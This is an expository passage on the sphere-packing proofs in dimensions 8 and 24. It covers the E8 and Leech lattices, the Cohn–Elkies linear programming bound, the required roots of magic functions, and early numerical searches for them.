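# Modular forms and magic functions in the sphere-packing proofs for dimensions 8 and 24

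## The sphere packing problem and the E8 and Leech lattices

The sphere packing problem asks for the largest fraction of space that equal balls can cover if they may touch but not overlap. In n-dimensional space, a ball of radius r is the set of points within distance r of a centre, with distance computed from the n coordinates by Pythagoras's rule. Until 2016 mathematicians knew the answer only in dimensions 1, 2 and 3. In March of that year Maryna Viazovska solved the problem in dimension 8, and a week later she and four co-authors solved it in dimension 24. The best packings in these dimensions come from two very symmetrical arrangements of points, the E8 lattice and the Leech lattice. Each proof depends on a "magic" function built from modular forms, a class of functions from number theory.

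Cohn (2016) explains in *Packing, coding, and ground states* how high-dimensional sphere packing applies to communication. A radio signal described by n measurements is a point in n-dimensional space, and noise moves that point by a distance of up to ε. A receiver can tell two signals apart when the balls of radius ε around them do not overlap. Finding a large set of reliable signals therefore means packing these balls densely, and n can be in the hundreds or thousands.

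### Packings and their density

Space is infinite, so the fraction of it that a packing covers has to be defined using larger and larger regions. Viazovska (2017), in *The sphere packing problem in dimension 8*, takes a ball of radius R about the origin, measures the share of its volume that the packing covers, and lets R grow. The density of the packing is the limit superior of these shares, the largest value they keep coming arbitrarily close to as R grows. It exists even if the shares don't converge. The sphere packing constant Δₙ is the supremum of the densities of all packings in dimension n, the smallest number that none of these densities exceeds.

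These choices do not affect the value of Δₙ. *A Conceptual Breakthrough in Sphere Packing* (Cohn, 2016) quotes a theorem of Groemer that some packing attains Δₙ exactly, and that the share of space it covers converges to Δₙ whichever point one measures from. Such a packing is never strictly unique, because removing finitely many balls leaves the density unchanged. The size of the balls does not matter either, because scaling the whole packing preserves its density.

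Computing a density requires the volume of a ball, which in dimension n is

vol B(r) = π^(n/2) rⁿ / (n/2)!

where (n/2)! means Γ(n/2 + 1) when n is odd. Okounkov (2022), in *The magic of 8 and 24*, derives it by computing one integral twice. The integral of e^(−|y|²) over n-dimensional space is a product of n copies of the one-dimensional integral √π, so it equals π^(n/2). Cutting space into thin spherical shells instead, and writing v for the volume of the unit ball, gives the integral of e^(−r²) · n v r^(n−1) from 0 to infinity, which is v · (n/2)!. Equating the two results gives v. The factorial in the denominator outgrows any fixed power, so a ball of fixed radius, however large, has a volume that tends to zero as the dimension rises.

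### Lattices, duals and periodic packings

A lattice Λ is the set of all integer combinations of n independent vectors in n-dimensional space. Those n vectors span a parallelepiped, the fundamental cell, whose translates tile space with one lattice point per cell. The volume of the cell is the covolume of Λ, and it equals the absolute value of the determinant of the n vectors. If the shortest nonzero vector of Λ has length ℓ, then balls of radius ℓ/2 around the lattice points just touch, and the density is

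vol B(ℓ/2) / covolume(Λ).

A periodic packing is more flexible than a lattice packing because its centres form N shifted copies of one lattice. Each cell holds N balls, so the density is N times the volume of a ball divided by the covolume. Okounkov explains why a proof of an upper bound only has to consider periodic packings. Given a packing with density close to Δₙ, we choose a cube of side L in which the balls fill nearly that fraction of the volume. We delete every ball that crosses the boundary of the cube, then repeat the remaining balls in a grid of cubes that fills space. The cube holds on the order of Lⁿ balls, and at most a constant times Lⁿ⁻¹ of them meet the boundary, so the deletion lowers the density by at most a constant times 1/L, which is as small as we like for large enough L. Any upper bound that holds for all periodic packings therefore holds for every packing.

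Periodic packings come arbitrarily close to Δₙ, but it is not known in general whether they always reach it. Lattices alone probably do not reach it in every dimension. A lattice in dimension n has only about n² adjustable parameters, very few for filling gaps in a space whose volumes grow exponentially with n. Cohn noted in 2016 that the best known periodic packing in dimension 10 was more than 8% denser than the best known lattice packing.

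The dual Λ* of a lattice Λ consists of all vectors y whose inner product x·y with every x in Λ is an integer. Stretching Λ by a factor shrinks Λ* by the same factor, and the two covolumes are reciprocals of each other. An even unimodular lattice has covolume 1, equals its own dual, and has an even integer for every squared length. The second property follows from the other two. If every squared length is even, the identity 2x·y = |x+y|² − |x|² − |y|² makes every inner product an integer, so Λ lies inside Λ*. The number of shifted copies of Λ needed to fill Λ* is the ratio of the covolumes, which is covolume(Λ)². When the covolume is 1, this number is 1, so Λ = Λ*.

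Even unimodular lattices exist only in dimensions divisible by 8. Up to rotation and reflection, there is one in dimension 8, two in dimension 16, and 24 in dimension 24 (de Laat and Vallentin, 2016, *A Breakthrough in Sphere Packing*). In dimension 32 there are more than a billion.

### Dimensions 1, 2 and 3

On a line the balls are intervals, which can cover the whole line without overlapping, so Δ₁ = 1. In the plane the best arrangement is the honeycomb pattern, in which each disc touches six others. For discs of radius 1/2, each hexagonal cell has area √3/2, and the density is (π/4)/(√3/2) = π/√12 ≈ 0.9069. Axel Thue offered a proof in 1892 that some experts considered incomplete, and László Fejes Tóth gave a rigorous one in 1940.

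Johannes Kepler conjectured in 1611 that no sphere packing in three dimensions is denser than the pyramid in which greengrocers stack oranges, whose density is π/√18 ≈ 0.7405. Uncountably many other packings have the same density, which is one reason the problem is hard. Thomas Hales proved the conjecture in 1998 with 250 pages of argument and, according to *The Fields Medals 2022* (Freibeger, 2022), more than three gigabytes of code and data. The referees said they were 99% sure the proof was correct. Hales then led a project that verified the whole proof in formal logic, finishing in 2014.

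In dimensions 2 and 3, stacking optimal layers from the dimension below gives an optimal packing. This was easy to guess but hard to prove. In higher dimensions the guess becomes unreliable, and by dimension 10 stacking does not give the best packing.

### How much room balls leave

The simplest packing in any dimension puts a ball of radius 1/2 at every point with integer coordinates, one ball to each unit cube. In the plane it covers π/4 of the area, about 79%, and in three dimensions π/6, about 52%. In dimension 8 the same arrangement covers

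π⁴/4! × (1/2)⁸ = π⁴/6144 ≈ 0.016

of space, or 1.6%. In dimension 24 the figure is about 1.15 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The missing volume is near the corners of the cubes. The centre of a unit cube is 1/2 from the middle of each face in every dimension, but √n/2 from each corner. In dimension 8 the distance to a corner is √2 ≈ 1.414, so an extra ball centred there can have radius √2 − 1/2 ≈ 0.914, nearly twice the radius of the balls already in place.

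### The E8 lattice

A good packing in dimension 8 has to use those corners, and E8 does so with no slack. Cohn (2022), in *The work of Maryna Viazovska*, builds it in two steps. The first keeps only the integer points whose coordinates add up to an even number. These points form the checkerboard lattice D8. Its nearest points are √2 apart instead of 1, so the balls can grow to radius √2/2. The second step uses the point h = (½, ½, …, ½). In dimension n its distance from the nearest checkerboard point is √(n/4), which for n = 8 is exactly √2, the distance between neighbours in D8. A second copy of D8, shifted by h, therefore fits into the holes of the first, and the new balls touch the old ones. Below dimension 8 the holes are too small for balls of the same size, and above it the balls fit loosely and leave some space unused.

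In coordinates, E8 is the set of vectors (x₁, …, x₈) such that

- the xᵢ are all integers or all halves of odd integers, and
- x₁ + … + x₈ is an even integer.

Adding or subtracting two such vectors gives another, so this is a lattice. Its squared lengths are even. For an integer vector, xᵢ² and xᵢ have the same parity, so |x|² has the parity of the coordinate sum, which is even. A half-integer vector has the form y + h with y in D8, and

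|y + h|² = |y|² + (y₁ + … + y₈) + 2,

where all three terms are even. The covolume is just as quick to find. The integer points have covolume 1, dropping half of them doubles it to 2, and adding the shifted copy halves it again to 1. So E8 is even and unimodular, and hence its own dual.

The shortest nonzero vectors in E8 have length √2. Those with integer entries have two entries equal to ±1 and six equal to 0, which gives 28 × 4 = 112 vectors. Those with half-integer entries have every entry equal to ±½ and an even number of minus signs, which gives 2⁷ = 128. Each ball in the packing therefore touches 112 + 128 = 240 others. In 1979 Odlyzko and Sloane, and independently Levenshtein, proved that at most 240 non-overlapping balls in eight dimensions can touch another ball of the same size.

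The density follows from these numbers:

- the radius is half the shortest length, √2/2, and its eighth power is (1/2)⁴ = 1/16;
- the ball has volume (π⁴/4!) × 1/16 = π⁴/384;
- the covolume is 1, so the density is π⁴/384 ≈ 0.2537.

This is exactly 16 times the density of the cubic packing. Korkine and Zolotareff found the lattice in 1873, as a quadratic form, and in 1935 Blichfeldt proved that no lattice in dimension 8 packs more densely. His proof did not rule out a denser non-lattice packing.

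### The Leech lattice

The construction in dimension 24 follows the same plan of discarding half the points and filling the holes with a shifted copy, but it starts from something better than the integer points. The starting material is an error-correcting code, a set of strings of 0s and 1s that differ from each other in many places. The extended binary Golay code, which goes back to work by Marcel Golay in 1949, consists of 4096 strings of length 24. De Laat and Vallentin describe it through the icosahedron. Number the 12 vertices, and write a 12 × 12 table with a 0 wherever two different vertices share an edge and a 1 everywhere else, the diagonal included. Put the identity matrix to the left of the table. The code consists of all sums of the 12 resulting rows, with addition modulo 2. Each row has 1 + 7 = 8 ones, and in the whole code

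- one word has no ones and one word has 24,
- 759 words have eight ones and 759 have sixteen,
- 2576 words have twelve.

Every count of ones is a multiple of 4, and no nonzero word has fewer than eight.

The integer vectors x = (x₁, …, x₂₄) whose pattern of odd entries is a word of the Golay code form an even unimodular lattice when divided by √2. The same construction with the extended Hamming code, which has 16 words of length 8, gives a rotated copy of E8. The Golay code lattice, however, contains 48 vectors of length √2, which limit the ball radius to √2/2. They come from the integer vectors whose only nonzero entry is ±2, which satisfy the parity condition because their pattern of odd entries is the zero word.

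To remove all 48 short vectors, we keep only those x whose coordinate sum is divisible by 4. This discards half the lattice and doubles the covolume to 2. We then shift each discarded x, whose coordinate sum leaves remainder 2 on division by 4, by (½, …, ½) before dividing by √2, and add the resulting vectors back. This returns the covolume to 1, and the union of the two halves is the Leech lattice, which John Leech found in 1965.

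Its vectors are easiest to count after multiplying everything by √8, which makes all coordinates integers. A vector of length 2 then has squared length 32, and three shapes are possible:

| Entries after scaling by √8 | How many | Count |
|---|---|---|
| two entries ±4, the rest 0 | 276 pairs of places × 4 signs | 1,104 |
| eight entries ±2 on a Golay word, the rest 0 | 759 words × 128 signs | 97,152 |
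| one entry ±3, the rest ±1 | 4096 words × 24 places | 98,304 |

The total is 196,560. Only half of the 256 sign patterns in the middle row are allowed, because the number of minus signs must be even. In the bottom row, the codeword and the position of the 3 determine all the signs. The lattice is even and has no nonzero vectors shorter than 2, so its nonzero lengths all have the form √(2k) with k ≥ 2, and every such length occurs. The nonzero lengths in E8 are the same, except that k starts at 1. Conway showed in 1969 that the Leech lattice is the only even unimodular lattice in dimension 24 without vectors of length √2.

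The shortest nonzero vectors in the Leech lattice have length 2, so the balls have radius 1. Since the covolume is 1, the density equals the volume of the unit ball, π¹²/12!, which *The sphere packing problem in dimension 24* (Cohn, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) gives as 0.0019295743…. The packing leaves 99.8% of space empty, but it is 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, times as dense as the cubic packing in the same dimension. In Cohn's 2016 table of record densities for dimensions 1 to 36, the density falls with each added dimension except from 23 to 24, where it rises from 0.001905 to 0.001929.

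In 2004, Cohn and Abhinav Kumar found a computer-assisted proof that the Leech lattice is the densest lattice in 24 dimensions. As in dimension 8, it remained to show that no packing without a lattice structure is denser. A direct geometric approach, which works in the plane, would divide space into cells around the balls and bound the volume of each cell. Cohn considers this infeasible in 8 or 24 dimensions because there are too many possible cell shapes and ways to fit them together. The successful proofs used Fourier analysis instead.

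### The Fourier transform and Poisson summation

The Fourier transform of a function f on n-dimensional space is the function

f̂(y) = ∫ f(x) e^(−2πi x·y) dx,

with the integral over the whole space. The number f̂(y) measures how much of the pure wave with frequency vector y the function f contains. At y = 0 the wave is constant, so f̂(0) is the integral of f. The inversion theorem recovers f from its transform by nearly the same formula,

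f(x) = ∫ f̂(y) e^(2πi x·y) dy,

and the change of sign in the exponent means that transforming twice gives f(−x). If f is even, two transforms return f itself.

The theory is simpler when f is a radial Schwartz function. A radial function depends only on the distance r = |x| from the origin, so it can be written as a function f(r) of one variable. Its Fourier transform is also radial, but the same f(r) can have different transforms in 8 and 24 dimensions. A Schwartz function is smooth and, together with all its derivatives, decays faster than any inverse power of the distance. The Gaussian e^(−π|x|²) is a Schwartz function, but 1/(1 + |x|²) is not, because it decays only like the inverse square. The transform of a Schwartz function is also Schwartz, and all the sums and integrals below converge for such functions.

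Gaussians have an especially simple transform. For t > 0,

e^(−πt|x|²) has the transform t^(−n/2) e^(−π|y|²/t),

so a wide Gaussian turns into a narrow one and the reverse, and for t = 1 the Gaussian is its own transform.

Poisson summation connects all this to lattices. For a Schwartz function f and a lattice Λ,

Σ f(x) over x in Λ = (1/covolume(Λ)) × Σ f̂(y) over y in Λ*.

Cohn recommends a slightly more general version, in which the reason for the identity is plain. Shift the lattice by a vector v and consider the sum of f(x + v) over all x in Λ as a function of v. Moving v by a lattice vector only reorders the terms, so the sum is periodic and has a Fourier series. The waves with the right periodicity are e^(2πi y·v) with y in the dual lattice, by the very definition of the dual. The coefficient of such a wave is an average over one cell of the lattice, and the sum over Λ unfolds that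 average into an integral over all of space, which gives f̂(y)/covolume(Λ). Hence

Σ f(x + v) over x in Λ = (1/covolume(Λ)) × Σ f̂(y) e^(2πi y·v) over y in Λ*,

and v = 0 is the formula above. The shifted version is the one needed for periodic packings, whose centres are several shifted copies of a lattice.

A numerical check is easy in dimension 1, where the integers are their own dual and have covolume 1. For the Gaussian with t = 2 the two sides are

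1 + 2e^(−2π) + 2e^(−8π) + … = 1.0037349… = (1/√2)(1 + 2e^(−π/2) + 2e^(−2π) + …).

The term at 0 makes up nearly all of the sum on the left, while the neighbouring terms make up almost a third of the sum on the right.

For E8 and the Leech lattice the covolume disappears from the formula and both sums run over the same points. If f is radial, one can also group the points by length. For E8, with the vector counts that de Laat and Vallentin list, Poisson summation becomes

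f(0) + 240 f(√2) + 2160 f(2) + 6720 f(√6) + … = f̂(0) + 240 f̂(√2) + 2160 f̂(2) + 6720 f̂(√6) + …

and for the Leech lattice, with the transform now taken in 24 dimensions,

f(0) + 196,560 f(2) + 16,773,120 f(√6) + … = f̂(0) + 196,560 f̂(2) + 16,773,120 f̂(√6) + ….

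## The linear programming bound of Cohn and Elkies, 2003

Poisson summation relates the points of a lattice to the points of its dual. In 2003, Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies showed in *New upper bounds on sphere packings I* how to use the formula without knowing where those points are, as a proof about all packings requires. If a function f and its Fourier transform have the right signs, dropping every term except those at the origin leaves a valid inequality. Each such f gives an upper bound on the density of every packing in its dimension.

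### Delsarte's bounds for codes

The idea came from coding theory. In 1972 Philippe Delsarte used linear programming to bound the number of words in a binary code. Khare (2026), in *The Entrywise Calculus and Dimension-Free Positivity Preservers*, traces the method from there to a 1977 paper by Delsarte, Goethals and Seidel on spherical codes. A spherical code is a finite set of points on the unit sphere, any two of which are at least a given angle ψ apart.

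The spherical bound uses the Gegenbauer polynomials G₀ = 1, G₁, G₂, …, scaled so that each equals 1 at t = 1. For any points ξ₁, ξ₂, … on the sphere, the sum of Gₖ(ξᵢ·ξⱼ) over all pairs i, j is never negative. The bound comes from a combination f = c₀ + c₁G₁ + c₂G₂ + … in which c₀ is positive, no other coefficient is negative, and f(t) ≤ 0 for t between −1 and cos ψ. For a code of N points, the sum of f(ξᵢ·ξⱼ) over all N² pairs is at most N f(1), because the N pairs with i = j contribute N f(1) and the others contribute zero or less. The sum is also at least c₀N², because the constant term contributes c₀N² and the other terms contribute zero or more. Hence N ≤ f(1)/c₀.

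For balls touching a central ball in dimension 8, the angle ψ is 60°. Odlyzko and Sloane used

f(t) = (320/3)(t + 1)(t + ½)² t² (t − ½),

for which c₀ = 1 and f(1) = 240, exactly the number of neighbours each ball has in E8. The roots of this polynomial are −1, −½, 0 and ½. These are the inner products that occur between different shortest vectors of E8, once those vectors are scaled to length 1.

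In 1978 Kabatiansky and Levenshtein derived bounds for sphere packings from bounds for spherical codes. Cohn and Elkies bounded packings directly in n-dimensional space, and D. V. Gorbachev independently found essentially the same theorem. In *Sphere packing bounds via spherical codes* (2012), Cohn and Zhao proved that the direct bound is at least as strong as Kabatiansky and Levenshtein's in every dimension.

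### The theorem

Suppose f is a real-valued Schwartz function on n-dimensional space and r is a positive number such that

- f(0) = f̂(0) = 1,
- f(x) ≤ 0 whenever |x| ≥ r, and
- f̂(y) ≥ 0 for every y.

Then no sphere packing in dimension n has density greater than vol B(r/2), the volume of a ball of radius r/2.

The value 1 in the first condition is only a normalisation, and any common positive value will do. Nor does f have to be a Schwartz function. Cohn and Elkies ask only that |f(x)| and |f̂(x)| stay below a constant times (1 + |x|)^(−n−δ) for some δ > 0, which is enough for Poisson summation. Their main statement also fixes r = 1 and lets f(0) and f̂(0) differ, with the bound

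vol B(1/2) × f(0)/f̂(0).

Stretching f converts one version into the other. Replacing f(x) by f(x/s) multiplies f̂(0) by sⁿ and leaves f(0) unchanged. Choosing sⁿ = f(0)/f̂(0) therefore makes the two values equal, and the distance 1 becomes r = s.

A smaller r gives a better bound, but the three conditions limit how small r can be. Since f̂ is nowhere negative, f is a sum, with nonnegative weights, of waves that all peak at the origin, so f(x) ≤ f(0) = 1 for all x. The integral of f is f̂(0), which must also be 1. Only points within distance r of the origin can contribute positively to that integral, and together they contribute at most vol B(r). So vol B(r) ≥ 1, and the bound vol B(r/2) is at least 2⁻ⁿ for every choice of f.

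### The proof for lattices

Let Λ be a lattice with covolume V, scaled so that its shortest nonzero vectors have length r. The balls have radius r/2, and the packing has density vol B(r/2)/V, so for Λ the theorem is equivalent to V ≥ 1.

By Poisson summation,

f(0) ≥ Σ f(x) over x in Λ = (1/V) × Σ f̂(y) over y in Λ* ≥ f̂(0)/V.

The first inequality holds because every nonzero x in Λ has length at least r, so the omitted terms are zero or negative. The second holds because the terms omitted on the right are zero or positive. Since f(0) = f̂(0) = 1, the inequalities give 1 ≥ 1/V, so V ≥ 1.

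The dual lattice appears in the proof, but nothing about it matters except that it contains the origin.

### The proof for periodic packings

Now let the centres be N shifted copies of Λ, made up of the points x + tⱼ with x in Λ and j from 1 to N. We scale the packing so that the balls have radius r/2 and any two centres are at least r apart. The density is N × vol B(r/2)/V, and this time the claim is that V ≥ N.

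The difference between two centres has the form x + tⱼ − tₖ. Applying the shifted Poisson formula with v = tⱼ − tₖ gives

Σ f(x + tⱼ − tₖ) over x in Λ = (1/V) × Σ f̂(y) e^(2πi y·(tⱼ − tₖ)) over y in Λ*.

For a single pair j, k this is no help, because the exponentials on the right are complex numbers with no fixed sign. The remedy is to add the equations for all N² pairs, including those with j = k. Each f̂(y) on the right then has the factor

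Σ e^(2πi y·tⱼ) e^(−2πi y·tₖ) over all j and k,

which is the product of a sum over j and a sum over k. If S(y) stands for the sum of e^(2πi y·tⱼ) over j, the sum over k is its complex conjugate, so the product is |S(y)|². This is never negative. With two shifts, 0 and t, for example, it equals 2 + 2 cos(2π y·t), which varies between 0 and 4.

The combined equation is

Σ f(x + tⱼ − tₖ) over all x, j, k = (1/V) × Σ f̂(y) |S(y)|² over y in Λ*.

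On the left, the terms with x = 0 and j = k contribute N f(0). Every other term is the value of f at the difference between two distinct centres, which is at least r long, so it is at most zero. On the right no term is negative, and the one at y = 0 is N² f̂(0)/V because S(0) = N. Therefore

N f(0) ≥ N² f̂(0)/V,

and V ≥ N. Periodic packings come arbitrarily close to the greatest density, so the bound holds for all packings.

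*New upper bounds on sphere packings II* (Cohn, 2002) gives the original proof, which is longer than this one. It is an argument about theta series, which are generating functions that count the vectors of each length in a lattice.

The proof starts from an exact identity and keeps only one kind of term on each side, which looks wasteful. Cohn points out that there is little choice, because the discarded terms depend on the packing, and that they are generally small. For the best packings in dimensions 8 and 24, they are zero.

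### Radial functions and linear programs

It is enough to consider radial functions f. The theorem's conditions do not depend on direction, and rotating a function rotates its Fourier transform in the same way, so if f satisfies the conditions, every rotation of f does too. The average of f over all rotations is radial, and it satisfies the conditions with the same r because averaging preserves equations and inequalities.

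That reduces the search to functions of one variable. For radial f the Fourier transform is the one-dimensional integral

f̂(y) = 2π |y|^(−α) ∫ f(s) J_α(2πs|y|) s^(n/2) ds, from s = 0 to infinity,

where α = n/2 − 1 and J_α is a Bessel function, an oscillating function that plays the part of the cosine here. The dimension enters through α and the power of s.

Cohn and Elkies also prove a version of the bound for packings by translated copies of any convex body C symmetric about the origin. It requires f ≤ 0 outside C. Averaging f over rotations generally fails in this version because rotating C changes the problem.

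A linear program maximizes or minimizes a linear expression in some unknowns, subject to linear equations and inequalities. Fixing r and requiring f̂(0) = 1 puts the search for f in this form. The bound is then f(0) × vol B(r/2), so the task is to minimize f(0). The unknowns are the values of f, and each f̂(y) is linear in them because it is an integral of those values against fixed weights. The condition f ≤ 0 gives one linear inequality for each distance from r onwards, and f̂ ≥ 0 gives one for each frequency. The program has infinitely many unknowns and constraints, but any f that satisfies the constraints gives a correct bound, even if it is far from the best.

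*Dual Linear Programming Bounds for Sphere Packing via Discrete Reductions* (2022) points out that replacing f(x) by cⁿ f(cx) and r by r/c leaves the bound unchanged. One can therefore solve the linear program at any convenient r and then rescale the solution so that f(0) = f̂(0).

### Dimension 1

On the line, the theorem can be applied by hand. Let f be the triangle function, equal to 1 − |x| for |x| ≤ 1 and 0 elsewhere. Its value at x is the length of the overlap between two intervals of length 1 whose centres are x apart. In other words, f is the convolution with itself of the function that equals 1 on [−½, ½] and 0 outside. The Fourier transform turns convolution into multiplication, and the transform of the interval function is

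∫ e^(−2πixy) dx from −½ to ½ = sin(πy)/(πy).

So f̂(y) = (sin πy / πy)², which is never negative. Both f(0) and f̂(0) equal 1, and f(x) ≤ 0 for |x| ≥ r = 1. The triangle function has corners, so it is not a Schwartz function, but it decays fast enough for the weaker condition that Cohn and Elkies use. The theorem bounds the density by the length of the interval [−½, ½], which is 1. Intervals can cover the line, so this bound is sharp, meaning it equals the true packing density.

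Let f be the convolution with itself of the function that equals 1 on a ball of radius ½ and 0 outside, and let v be the volume of that ball. Then f(0) = v, f̂(0) = v², and f vanishes from distance 1 onwards, so the bound is v × f(0)/f̂(0) = 1 in every dimension. This bound is trivial, since no packing has density above 1. It is sharp in dimension 1 only because intervals can fill the line without gaps.

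### The values of r needed in dimensions 8 and 24

The theorem would settle dimension 8 if some f satisfied its conditions with r = √2, the shortest distance in E8. The bound would then be vol B(√2/2) = π⁴/384, the density of E8. In dimension 24 the required value is r = 2, the shortest distance in the Leech lattice, and the bound would be vol B(1) = π¹²/12!, the density of the Leech packing. The bound matches the density in both cases because a lattice with covolume 1 and shortest length r has density vol B(r/2), which is also the theorem's bound when f is nonpositive from distance r onward.

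No f can improve on these values, since the theorem would then contradict the existence of the lattices. Coming close is not enough, because the bound grows like rⁿ. If r is 1% too large, the bound is 8% above the density of E8 in dimension 8 and 27% above that of the Leech lattice in dimension 24.

Cohn calls an auxiliary function a magic function if its bound equals the density of a known packing. Cohn and Elkies conjectured from numerical evidence that magic functions exist in dimensions 8 and 24, but they had no formula for either.

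### The roots of a magic function

The proof of the theorem leads to strong conditions on any magic function. Suppose f has r = √2 in dimension 8, and apply the lattice argument to E8. Since V = 1, the chain of inequalities becomes

f(0) ≥ Σ f(x) = Σ f̂(y) ≥ f̂(0) = f(0),

with both sums over E8. The two ends are equal, so all the terms that the proof drops must add up to zero on each side. On the left none of them is positive and on the right none is negative, so every one is zero. Hence f and f̂ both vanish at every nonzero point of E8. For a radial f, this means at every distance √(2k) with k = 1, 2, 3, …. For the Leech lattice the same reasoning gives every √(2k) with k ≥ 2.

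Dropping the assumption that f is radial would not loosen these conditions. If f proves that E8 is optimal, it proves the same for every rotated copy of E8, so it must vanish on whole spheres around the origin. Cohn and Elkies could not rule out a non-radial magic function, but they thought it would be strange for one to vanish on all these spheres.

Beyond √2, the function f is never positive, so it touches zero from below at 2, √6, √8 and so on. Its derivative is also zero at these points, which makes each one a double root. The transform f̂ is never negative, so it touches zero from above and has a double root at every √(2k), including √2.

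The point √2 is different for f. If f were already nonpositive a little before √2, the theorem would hold with a smaller r and prove a bound below the density of E8, which is impossible. So f has to cross from positive to negative at √2, and a simple root is the natural way to do so. Strictly, the signs only force a root of odd order at √2 and roots of even order elsewhere. Slipper (2018), in *Modular Magic*, explains that higher orders would constrain f even more, so it is simplest to look for the lowest ones:

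| | Dimension 8 | Dimension 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple root of f | √2 | 2 |
| Double roots of f | 2, √6, √8, … | √6, √8, √10, … |
| Double roots of f̂ | √2, 2, √6, … | 2, √6, √8, … |

Conversely, a radial Schwartz function f with exactly these roots solves the packing problem in its dimension. Poisson summation over the lattice reduces to f(0) = f̂(0), because all other terms vanish. Since f̂ has only double roots, it never changes sign, and multiplying f by −1 if necessary makes f̂ nonnegative. Then f(0) is positive, f changes sign only at the shortest lattice length, and all the conditions of the theorem hold.

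The sphere packing problem in these two dimensions therefore becomes a question of how to give both f and its Fourier transform f̂ the required roots. It is easy to do this for either function alone, but changing one changes the other everywhere.

In dimension 1, building f from its roots does work. The lengths of the nonzero integers are 1, 2, 3, …, so f needs a simple root at 1 and double roots from 2 onwards. The obvious product with those roots is

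f(x) = (1 − x²)(1 − x²/4)²(1 − x²/9)² … = (1/(1 − x²)) × (sin πx / πx)²,

which is nonpositive for |x| ≥ 1. Its transform is

f̂(y) = 1 − |y| + sin(2π|y|)/(2π) for |y| ≤ 1,

and 0 for larger |y|. Between 0 and 1 the derivative of f̂ is cos(2πy) − 1, which is never positive, so f̂ falls from 1 to 0 without going below zero. This is a second magic function for the line, different from the triangle function, and any weighted average of the two is another.

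Cohn and Elkies found that the corresponding products in higher dimensions seemed intractable. They also proved that a magic function for E8 or the Leech lattice, unlike both examples on the line, cannot have a transform that vanishes outside some ball. Suppose f̂ were zero outside a ball of radius R. Then f(r) would extend to complex values of r and grow no faster than a constant times e^(2πR|r|). By Jensen's formula, which relates the growth of a complex function to the number of its roots, f would have at most on the order of T roots between 0 and T. But f must vanish at the vector lengths √(2k) of the lattice, and about T²/2 of these are less than T. The same argument with f and f̂ exchanged shows that f cannot vanish outside a ball either.

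### Uniqueness

If a magic function f has only the required roots beyond the shortest lattice length, its existence also implies that no other periodic packing is as dense. Cohn and Elkies worked out this argument in 2003, when the existence of such a function was still a conjecture.

We can scale any periodic packing of density π⁴/384 in dimension 8 so that its balls have radius √2/2, and move it so that one centre is at the origin. Its density is N × vol B(√2/2)/V, and π⁴/384 is vol B(√2/2), so V = N and there is on average one centre per unit of volume. The inequality N f(0) ≥ N² f̂(0)/V then becomes an equality, and again every dropped term must be zero. So f vanishes at the distance between any two distinct centres. These distances are at least √2, and the only roots of f in that range are square roots of even integers, so every distance has this form.

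That is enough to identify the packing. For any two centres x and y, |x|², |y|² and |x − y|² are all even, so x·y is an integer by the same identity as for even unimodular lattices. Let L be the set of integer combinations of the centres. Inner products in L are integers and squared lengths are even, so distinct points are at least √2 apart and L is a lattice.

The square of the covolume of L is the determinant of a matrix of inner products, which is a positive integer, so the covolume is at least 1 and L has at most one point per unit of volume. But L contains all the centres, and there is one centre per unit of volume, so L has covolume 1. Every point of L is also a centre, because if one were not, the corresponding point in every cell of the periodic packing would not be either, and there would be fewer than one centre per unit of volume. The packing is therefore an even unimodular lattice,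 and the only one in dimension 8 is E8.

In dimension 24 the argument is the same up to this point, but there are 24 even unimodular lattices. The centres are at least 2 apart, which rules out vectors of length √2 and leaves only the Leech lattice.

The argument uses the roots of f but not those of f̂. Viazovska's theorem about the magic function g for dimension 8 included the condition that g and ĝ vanish only where |x|² is a positive even integer. The uniqueness of E8 among periodic packings followed immediately.

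The argument works only when the density is exactly maximal, because otherwise the dropped terms may be nonzero. *A quantitative stability result for the sphere packing problem* (2023) proves explicit estimates for how close nearly optimal packings must be to E8 or the Leech lattice.

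## Numerical evidence that the right function exists, 2003 to 2016

For thirteen years nobody had a formula for a magic function in dimension 8 or 24, but mathematicians could compute functions that came very close to one. The resulting bounds were only slightly above the densities of E8 and the Leech lattice. Some of the computed functions' coefficients were also unexpectedly simple fractions, which suggested that an exact formula existed.

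### Polynomials times a Gaussian

A computer search needs functions with finitely many adjustable numbers and with Fourier transforms that are easy to write down. Cohn and Elkies used functions of the form p(2π|x|²) e^(−π|x|²), where p is a polynomial. The transform has the same form with a different polynomial, and Laguerre polynomials make the change simple. With α = n/2 − 1, these start with L₀(u) = 1 and L₁(u) = 1 + α − u, and continue by the rule

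k Lₖ(u) = (2k − 1 + α − u) Lₖ₋₁(u) − (k + α − 1) Lₖ₋₂(u).

The function Lₖ(2π|x|²) e^(−π|x|²) is a Fourier eigenfunction with eigenvalue (−1)ᵏ. The Fourier transform therefore flips the signs of the terms with odd k in any linear combination of these functions.

Cohn and Kumar, in *The densest lattice in twenty-four dimensions*, give an example in the plane that is small enough to check by hand. With u = 2π|x|², their polynomial is

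22486 L₀ − 1296 L₁ − 1674 L₂ + 1296 L₃ = 20812 + 756u + 1107u² − 216u³.

Flipping the signs of the L₁ and L₃ terms gives the polynomial for the transform,

20812 + 5940u − 2781u² + 216u³ = (43 + 24u)(3u − 22)²,

which is never negative for u ≥ 0. The two polynomials agree at u = 0, and f is negative from |x| = 1.084 onwards. The linear programming bound is therefore π/4 × 1.084² ≈ 0.923, less than 2% above the true density of 0.907.

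The double root at u = 22/3 keeps the transform nonnegative. Requiring a root of f or f̂ at a given distance gives a linear equation in the coefficients, so a computer can impose many roots at once, but it is difficult to decide where to put them.

### The search by Cohn and Elkies

Cohn and Elkies first replaced the infinite linear program with finite ones, but found this cumbersome and generally ineffective. They had more success working with the roots directly. Any radial f is the sum of f₊ = (f + f̂)/2, which is its own transform, and f₋ = (f − f̂)/2, whose transform is −f₋. They built these two parts in turn:

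- They combined L₁, L₃, …, L₄ₘ₊₃ into a function f₋ with a root at the origin and double roots at m chosen distances. These 2m + 1 conditions on 2m + 2 coefficients should leave only the overall scale free.
- A computer nudged the m distances to reduce r, the point where f₋ last changes sign, until no small change helped.
- They combined L₀, L₂, …, L₄ₘ₊₂ into a function f₊ with the same double roots, chosen so that f̂ = f₊ − f₋ also had a double root at r.

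The values f(0) and f̂(0) agree because f₋(0) = 0. The construction does not guarantee the right signs between the chosen roots, but the signs were right in every case Cohn and Elkies computed.

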